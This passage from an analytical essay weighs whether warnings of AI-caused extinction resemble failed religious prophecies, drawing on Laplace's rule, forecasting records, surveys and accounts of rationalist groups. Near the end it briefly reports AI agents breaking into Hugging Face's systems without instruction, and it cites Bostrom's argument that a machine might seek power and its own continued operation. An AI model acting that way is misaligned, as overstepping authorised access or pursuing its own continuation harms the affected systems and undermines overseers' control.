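The rule assumes that the trials are alike and that every success rate was equally likely before the first trial. If, for example, 200 people had prophesied the end of the world and all had been wrong, the next prophecy of the same kind would have a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%.

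Suppose the new prophet offers specific evidence that is 20 times as likely to exist if the warning is sound as if it isn't. The odds were 1 to 201, so they become 20 to 201, and the probability rises to 20 ÷ 221, or about 9%. A government that believed there was a 9% chance of human extinction would have few more urgent problems. If the evidence were only twice as likely, the probability would be about 1%, and if it were 200 times as likely, about 50%.

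The starting figure is also open to dispute, because Laplace's rule probably sets it too high. The rule gives the first prophecy an even chance of being true. It would also give Cegłowski's robed visitors a 1 in 202 chance of being right if they predicted extinction, and a 0.5% chance of losing eight billion people is equivalent to 40 million expected deaths. Governments would then have to spend heavily in response to every new prophet, which nobody believes they should. A sceptic who started at 1 in 100,000 and accepted the same evidence, which raises the odds twentyfold, would reach only 0.02%. Cegłowski complains that AI alarmists multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities, and the complaint fits 0.02% much better than 9%. So the two sides disagree about which past claims the warning resembles and how strong the specific evidence is.

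### Revelations and technical warnings

The historian Thomas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, gives a reason not to class warnings of extinction as religious prophecies. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction ends morality while the physical universe continues. He considers extinction a distinctly modern idea. He also thinks old religious expectations can distort how people discuss it, and admits that he may have overreached in this way in his own book. But he denies that this makes the fear of extinction illegitimate.

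If AI warnings belong with other technical warnings, the record is mixed. In the 1970s chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. Scientists later found a hole in it over Antarctica, and governments restricted the gases. The warning was sound even though the worst never happened. Warnings of nuclear war are harder to judge, because decades without one are compatible with either a small risk or a large risk that people were lucky to escape. There is a similar doubt about Y2K. The biologist Paul Ehrlich was clearly wrong when he announced in 1968 that the battle to feed humanity was over, since the mass starvation he expected within years did not follow.

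Counting every averted disaster as a false alarm makes successful prevention look foolish. But a defender can excuse almost any failed warning by claiming that somebody averted the disaster. The warning about ozone depletion avoids this problem because scientists measured the damage while it was happening.

The choice of reference class can matter more than everything else. If, again for illustration, 5 of 20 comparable technical warnings had been sound, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 6 in 22 chance, or 27%, and the same twentyfold evidence would raise that to 88%. That figure is suspect because, if the AI warning counts as technical on the strength of the engineering arguments, those arguments have already raised the estimate once, and it would be a mistake to count them again at full strength.

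Several critics use Ehrlich as the comparison, which avoids any appeal to religion. Big Think's *Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come* compares his predictions with Yudkowsky's remark that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Most of those children will not start until 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to judge that remark. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world must go on before a prophet admits that the reason for expecting its end was wrong. The article says that Yudkowsky will never name a date by which he would admit this.

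Brand asks a good question, but a date may be the wrong thing to ask for. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The warning in the title depends on somebody building a superhuman machine, so years without one do not refute it. A series of increasingly capable systems that turn out to be safe could count against it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten compared this to a patient who takes ever larger doses of a supposed poison, and asked when the doctor should admit that it is harmless. The answer depends on whether the theory predicted harm at the smaller doses, so people who issue the warning should say in advance what they expect from weaker systems.

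According to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares write that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised or ignored, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. The reviewer replies that it is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, and that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The ignored dangers show that people can be wrong to dismiss warnings, but not how often they are. Yudkowsky's failed prediction is a reason to trust his judgement less, particularly about timing. The reviewer accepts this but still holds that a "serial doom-monger" can be right.

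### Nobody left to count

Another problem with counting failed prophecies of extinction is that nobody would be alive to record one that came true. Any society that looks back over its history will find no fulfilled prophecies of extinction, whether such prophecies are almost always false or quite often true. An unbroken run of failures is therefore much weaker evidence against prophecies of extinction than it would be against prophecies of earthquakes. Ćirković wrote the chapter on selection effects of this kind in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

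The effect applies to few of the failed prophecies, because most predicted events that would have left survivors to record them, such as Christ's return in 1844 or a famine that killed hundreds of millions in the 1970s. If 190 of the 200 imaginary prophecies were of this kind, removing the other ten would change the result of Laplace's rule only from 1 in 202 to 1 in 192. Yudkowsky can reasonably say that survival to date is weak evidence against extinction warnings in general, but that doesn't excuse failed predictions of lesser disasters, or of developments that were supposed to come before the end. Even if we ignore the record of failed prophecies, a warning still needs evidence of its own.

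### The charge of faith

Some critics say there is no such evidence, and that the belief rests on faith. Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord make this charge formally in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011). They describe three possible bases for beliefs about "weighty", unseen things such as God or the Singularity. Rationalists require a proof or at least a good argument, empiricists require direct perception, and fideists believe without evidence or even against it. The Bringsjords reject the arguments for a Singularity within about a century, and nobody can yet perceive one, so they classify believers as fideists. They add that what people can perceive counts against it, since a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any computer that tries to converse, though nobody could offer that as evidence today.

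Readers in a LessWrong thread about Charlie Stross noticed that the Bringsjords promise to debunk arguments for the Singularity, so believers evidently have some. Someone who relies on a bad argument is mistaken, but isn't believing on faith. The three categories also leave little room for ordinary forecasting. An economist who predicts a recession hasn't proved or seen it, but has evidence about how likely it is.

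Vinge made a similar point in a published reply to a longer version. He wrote that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics and that nobody can run a decisive experiment on the future of technology. He recommended that planners consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks that would favour one over another. He also didn't mind the word "fideism", and thought that some fideism in entrepreneurs helps produce innovations. The longer version also pointed out that human-level AI is not certain, because human minds might conceivably do things that no ordinary computer can. But a warning can be justified without certainty if the probability is high enough to matter.

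The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi made the charge more mockingly in 2015, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*. He attributed three dogmas to a "Church of Singularitarians": that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may well dominate humanity, and that the present generation must prevent this or make the outcome benign. He called the view irrefutable, "like all views based on faith". He agreed that people would be in deep trouble if superintelligence appeared, but said they would be in deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse did. The Loebner Prize was a contest based on the Turing test. Floridi promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won its gold medal before July 2018, and none did.

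Floridi is right that "if" and "could" prove very little. But Kurzweil's 2045 is a definite date that will pass, as Miller's did, so at least some Singularitarians can be refuted. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022), Floridi compares the Singularity to Bertrand Russell's undetectable teapot in orbit, but allows that evidence from computer science could make it plausible. He also says there that foreseeable machines have the intelligence of an abacus, namely zero, although they will act successfully in more and more areas. This is less reassuring than he intends, because a machine that acts successfully without understanding anything could still do great harm if it pursued the wrong goal.

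More recent critics repeat the complaint about evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, write that readers would expect Yudkowsky and Soares's book to be filled with evidence, and that it isn't. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the matter, since their opponents say that their work will destroy the world. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects that software with a fixed goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom claims that a machine might seek more power and continued operation as means, because they would help it achieve almost any goal, so his argument does not require domination to be its ultimate purpose.

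Objections like Grba's concern the premises, where the charge of faith has to be settled. Cegłowski said in 2016 that AI risk was inaccessible to experiment "given our current technology", and MIRI agreed that the difficulty of testing was a huge problem. Researchers can now at least test whether working systems evade their controls. Lawfare's reviewer lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to give a machine the right aims, whether a machine with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. The reviewer doubts that the two men can settle these conclusively. Evidence can still make the answers more or less likely, which is all that the calculation above requires.

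### Becker, Ćirković and the wolf

The science journalist Adam Becker rejects both the hopes and the fears about AI. According to a review excerpted on Book Marks, his 2025 book *More Everything Forever* highlights the "quasi-spiritual" side of Silicon Valley's utopianism. Reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The Atlantic, Becker called Yudkowsky and Soares earnest but "just wrong", and said they had failed to make an evidence-based scientific case.

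Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, attacks Becker's book at length and defends research on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He argues that no future of any kind is possible unless people manage these risks. He also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI impossible while demanding regulation to stop companies from building it. This would be a contradiction if the regulation's only purpose were to prevent superintelligence, but a sceptic can want to regulate AI companies because of the harm their existing products do.

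Ćirković calls the claim that AI will exterminate humanity "unsupported nonsense and potentially very dangerous crying wolf", and cites Yudkowsky and Soares's book as his example. He accepts the study of extinction as a serious field but rejects one of its most prominent warnings. Nobody could draw that distinction from the record of failed prophecies alone. Although the wolf does eventually come in the fable, the metaphor suits his worry about lost credibility.

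His reason comes from evolution, in which more advanced forms of life do not necessarily eliminate earlier ones. Bacteria survived the arrival of complex cells, and birds and lizards prospered alongside mammals. This is a good answer to the claim that AI will replace humanity simply because it is the next step in evolution. But his examples are large branches of life, and humanity is a single species. Plenty of single species have died out after a more capable competitor arrived, many of them because of humans. The argument also does not address the worry that people may build a powerful machine whose goals conflict with their survival.

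Ćirković does not use the likeness to religion as an argument against AI alarm. He mentions religion chiefly in a footnote on the critic Adam Kirsch, who quotes St Paul's promise that "we shall be changed". Ćirković complains that Kirsch treats the line only as traditional teaching about the end of the world and ignores its place among the cultural roots of transhumanism, so he apparently doesn't mind his own movement having religious roots.

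## Whether the biases Hughes described occur

Hughes warned about believers' judgement, so researchers can test his claim without settling whether the Singularity will come. He named four errors: optimism, pessimism, fatalism and messianism. He illustrated them with examples from history but didn't measure them. If he was right, people who expect the Singularity would be more likely than others to misjudge dates in the direction they hope for, neglect politics, overrate particular leaders or projects and, in a few cases, turn violent. Hardly anyone has made that comparison.

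### Predicted dates and the predictor's lifespan

The closest thing to a measurement in Hughes's chapter is Kevin Kelly's claim that most predictions of "electronic transcendence" fall within the predictor's own expected lifespan. The idea came from Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. She noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to download their minds into machines and thought the technology would arrive shortly before they expected to die. For a talk in 1993, she plotted the dates people had publicly predicted against the years they would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled that the years matched in every case, but Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

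Kelly tried again in 2007. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, reports that he and a researcher gathered every prediction of the Singularity they could find, along with the predictors' birthdates. In half the cases, the Singularity would arrive before the predictor died, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. Half falls short of "most", and 100 is a generous lifespan. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts. Kelly's version is also looser than Maes's, since a 25-year-old who expects the Singularity within fifty years satisfies it without picking a date near death.

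Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the stricter version in *How We're Predicting AI*. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI, compiled by the Singularity Institute, where Sotala worked. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and for 55 of those they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of the 55 dates, or 22%, fell within five years either side of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years centred on that death, about nine would have fallen in that range. The Institute had an interest in the answer, but the count is simple enough for a critic to repeat.

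Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a rival rule, that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away. Just over a third of the 95 dates were 16 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important and late enough to avoid embarrassment during a career. They also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from amateurs'. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) traced that conclusion to a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed, but the lifespan test does not depend on who counts as an expert.

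AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* instead checks whether age correlates with the predicted wait for AI, using a later version of the data. If people predicted that AI would arrive in their own last years, a 60-year-old would expect it decades sooner than a 30-year-old, and the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, practically zero. However, AI Impacts points out that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, whereas uploading might. Wishful thinking could therefore still affect predictions about uploading, as Maes believed. That would count against Kurzweil and Moravec, who hope for uploading, but would be little evidence about people who only expect powerful machines.

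### Forecasts since 2025

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

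The largest forecasting error seems to have come from people with no obvious millennial leanings. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on par with the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that an AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

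Company leaders erred in the direction Hughes would have predicted, but only slightly. Todd reckons that reading their six-month promises as six to 18 months would have worked well. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development and soon becomes superintelligent, was also slightly too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. At 75%, something they expected in a year takes 16 months. This error is optimistic about speed, or pessimistic for anyone who dreads the outcome, but it is small compared with the researchers' apparent error of 28 years.

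Other forecasters overestimated some results and underestimated others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, while the median for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo add that respondents expected 88% on a test of software repair, but the best system scored 81%.

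Recent successes don't make older predictions correct either. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu found that Zitron, a prominent sceptic, had called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, though its revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. But in 2022 Luu had reviewed predictions by well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, and judged them generally wrong in both their results and their reasoning.

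Even a perfect record of forecasting AI capabilities would not show that salvation or doom is coming. The errors of optimism and pessimism that Hughes described are about how good or bad the future will be, and a mathematics test score is not evidence of what goals a superintelligent machine would have, who would control it, or whether it would share its benefits. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. There is some evidence for warnings about control. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which shows that current agents can do serious things nobody told them to do. But the break-in falls far short of showing that AI will cause human extinction, and it has even less bearing on whether people will upload their minds.

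### Fatalism and politics

Hughes thought that all four errors make people underestimate collective political action. For pessimism, the recent record fits this poorly. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) expects AI to improve itself until agents cleverer than any living person exist, possibly within a couple of years, and fears that humanity may not survive. He is a very clear case of an apocalyptic Singularitarian, yet he responded by joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems.

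Others have appealed to governments. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the building of superintelligence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, wants treaties and democratic safeguards, and compares the controls AI needs with those on nuclear arms (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He spoke to the UN Security Council in September 2026. In October, Bengio and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator and for companies to disclose AI security breaches (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

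If Kurzweil's trends are as unstoppable as he thinks, there is much less for a campaign to do, so fatalism seems to fit confident optimism better than fear. But the campaigns do not show how common fatalism is, because people who have given up do not sign letters, and signing one takes little effort.

*End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* reports a broader survey, of American adults rather than Singularitarians. The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues developed the questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people and then surveyed 1,409 adults. Nearly a third of those adults expected the world to end within their lifetimes. The questionnaire covers how near people think the end is, whether humans or a divine power will cause it, how much influence they personally have, and whether the end will be good or bad.

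Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the researchers randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of global risk. One kind was technological and included unregulated AI. Participants then rated how severe the risk was, how much harm they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as spending a huge share of the national budget or imposing martial law.

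People who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, saw greater risks. Those who thought it was near also supported extreme measures more strongly, while those who expected a divine cause supported them less. This last result closely matches the fatalism Hughes described. But Singularitarians expect people to build the machines, which puts them closer to the respondents who took the risks most seriously.

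The survey's measure of action is awkward for this purpose because it counted both a vote for a larger budget and a vote for martial law as support for extreme measures. The first shows faith in collective action, whereas the second looks more like the taste for authoritarian shortcuts that Hughes also warned about. Participants who thought the end of the world would be good tolerated more risk but also supported extreme measures more, which puzzled the researchers. Hughes might have been less surprised, since he described movements that welcomed both the danger and the harsh remedy, but this is only a guess about why the respondents answered as they did.

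The findings held when the researchers controlled for conservatism, neuroticism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. But they are correlations, because people cannot be randomly assigned to believe in an apocalypse. If the five groups were roughly equal, only about 280 participants considered technology. Billet told DW that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others take it to mean a transformation that may lead to utopia.

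Evidence about climate change is also unsettled. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* quotes Billet as saying that dread of a climate apocalypse reduces young people's motivation to tackle the problem. That is in some tension with his finding that people who believe humans will cause the end of the world tend to take risks more seriously. A cross-national study, *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, calls the evidence linking end-times beliefs to climate attitudes mixed and cites young evangelicals who saw the apocalypse as a chance of renewal.

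### "Someone will build it anyway"

A different kind of resignation has appeared inside the AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September. Coxon said that "a kind of fatalism" kept his colleagues in their jobs. By his account, they had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as they could, even if they saw a decent chance that the whole thing would spiral out of control.

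This need not be fatalism in Hughes's sense. Someone who says "if we stop, a competitor will build it" may believe only that one company cannot change the outcome alone, and may be quite sure that an agreement among all the companies would. Economists call this a collective action problem, and it is a reason to want a treaty. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies ask for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of development. These employees evidently don't think the pace is beyond human control, even though most could do little to change it by resigning.

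One way to tell the two attitudes apart is to ask whether a binding agreement that everyone obeyed would make a difference. Kurzweil's view suggests that it would make little difference. Coxon's colleagues might well say that it would matter, but that nobody will ever sign one. The distinction then stops mattering in practice, because they behave as a fatalist would. Whether they are biased depends on how likely an agreement is.

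They have some historical grounds for doubt. Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to place the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. He also doubts that governments will regulate AI adequately in time. But the belief that a race is unstoppable is convenient for people whose salaries depend on it. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complained that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race to make those products more powerful.

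Bengio's history suggests a bias missing from Hughes's list. He says he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe his work was harmless in order to keep doing it. This is the opposite of apocalyptic pessimism, and a critic looking only for millennial errors would have missed it.

### Who is fit to build it

Bengio sees something close to messianism in the American AI companies. He writes that each believes it must reach self-improving AI before the others because only it would deploy the technology morally. He rejects this and argues that no company or country is ready to build such a system safely.

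That is a critic's description, and it combines two beliefs. A company might think that it alone can be trusted, which would be messianic, or that it is somewhat more careful than its rivals. The second belief could be true of one company, and holding it doesn't require claiming a special place in history. That belief can still lead every company to race, since each can think it is the more careful one.

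In the same letter, Bengio invites safety-minded researchers to leave the big companies and says that non-profits like LawZero, which he founded in 2025, need them. The Korea Times puts LawZero's funding from the Canadian and German governments at C$300 million. Bengio writes that he has never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control. He describes LawZero as one member of a small community rather than as a rival saviour, and he keeps asking for treaties, so his confidence in the project has not replaced politics in the way Hughes said messianism would. Benton comes closer to what Hughes recommended. He says that the problem is not one particular company and suspects that luck partly explains why Anthropic has not had an incident as bad as the one at Hugging Face.

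The best evidence of messianic feeling comes from small groups around the rationalist movement. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) draws on interviews with ten people connected with several such groups. Brennan belongs to the movement and knew many of the people involved, which brought unusual candour but also a personal stake. By Brennan's account, Yudkowsky implicitly promises readers of his essays on reasoning a place in a small elite that will shape the whole future of humanity. People who arrive hoping for such a role are often unemployed or mentally ill, and they tend to find that they lack the skills to work on AI safety. Some then attach themselves to any project that seems to offer a way to help.

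Members of two of these groups, Leverage Research and the Zizians, felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived. Leverage Research was an organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Some of its researchers spent hours questioning one another about their beliefs, and some came to think that demons were passing between their minds. The Zizians were a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists. An interviewee who knew them said that the stakes made small things seem enormous, but also made a gunfight with the police feel no more extraordinary than a quarrel about the dishes.

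But the same beliefs could also help people. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined Benton House, a group house for young rationalists. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to charity. Brennan found that groups with practical goals, such as writing code or publishing papers, usually stayed healthy. The groups that went wrong spent their days in tense discussions of one another's psychology. If Brennan is right, a sense of cosmic importance is not enough on its own to ruin a group, and isolation and the lack of any outside test of success matter a great deal.

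One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Ten interviews are not enough to test this. A test would require comparing the number of abusive groups among rationalists with the number among, say, start-ups, churches or student co-operatives of similar size, age and mental health. Brennan knows of about half a dozen abusive rationalist groups but does not know how many harmless ones exist.

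### Hughes's warning of violence

Hughes wrote that millennialists regard people who preach a mistaken version of the faith as worse than open opponents. He expected violence whenever believers give particular scientists, politicians or firms a special role in their story of the end times, as the Unabomber did with certain engineers. His other examples included the Oklahoma City bombing and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground.

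Hughes chose these cases because they ended in killing, so they cannot show how often such beliefs lead to it. Elsewhere in the chapter he mentions the Seventh-day Adventists and Jehovah's Witnesses, who have flourished for generations after failed prophecies without a comparable record of attacks. The warning is also too broad if it covers all talk of particular firms, because blaming a company for taking risks is very different from casting it as an enemy that believers must sweep aside. A few companies build the most powerful AI systems, and Bengio could hardly criticise their conduct without naming them.

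The Zizians are the obvious recent case. Brennan links them to six violent deaths, though the motives are much less certain than the deaths. A gun battle in Vermont killed a border agent and a member of the group. According to the writer Ian Leslie, another member's parents died of gunshot wounds to the head at their home in Pennsylvania. A man who seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog allegedly murdered the main witness in a case against several members. Brennan attributes the violence to the group's version of decision theory, under which they should always escalate when threatened, but calls any account of the group's inner workings speculative because there are no former members to interview.

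None of this matches the mechanism Hughes described. The dead included a witness, a border agent and the parents of a group member, and nothing suggests that their killers targeted them for helping to build AI. Fear of AI may have contributed to the group's sense of its own importance, but the same fear is common among rationalists, and Leslie writes that most of them are appalled by the Zizians. Attacks on AI companies or their staff would be a closer test. Even then, someone would have to show that the attackers acted on a belief about the end of the world rather than, say, anger over a lost job, and compare the number of attacks with the number on other hated industries.
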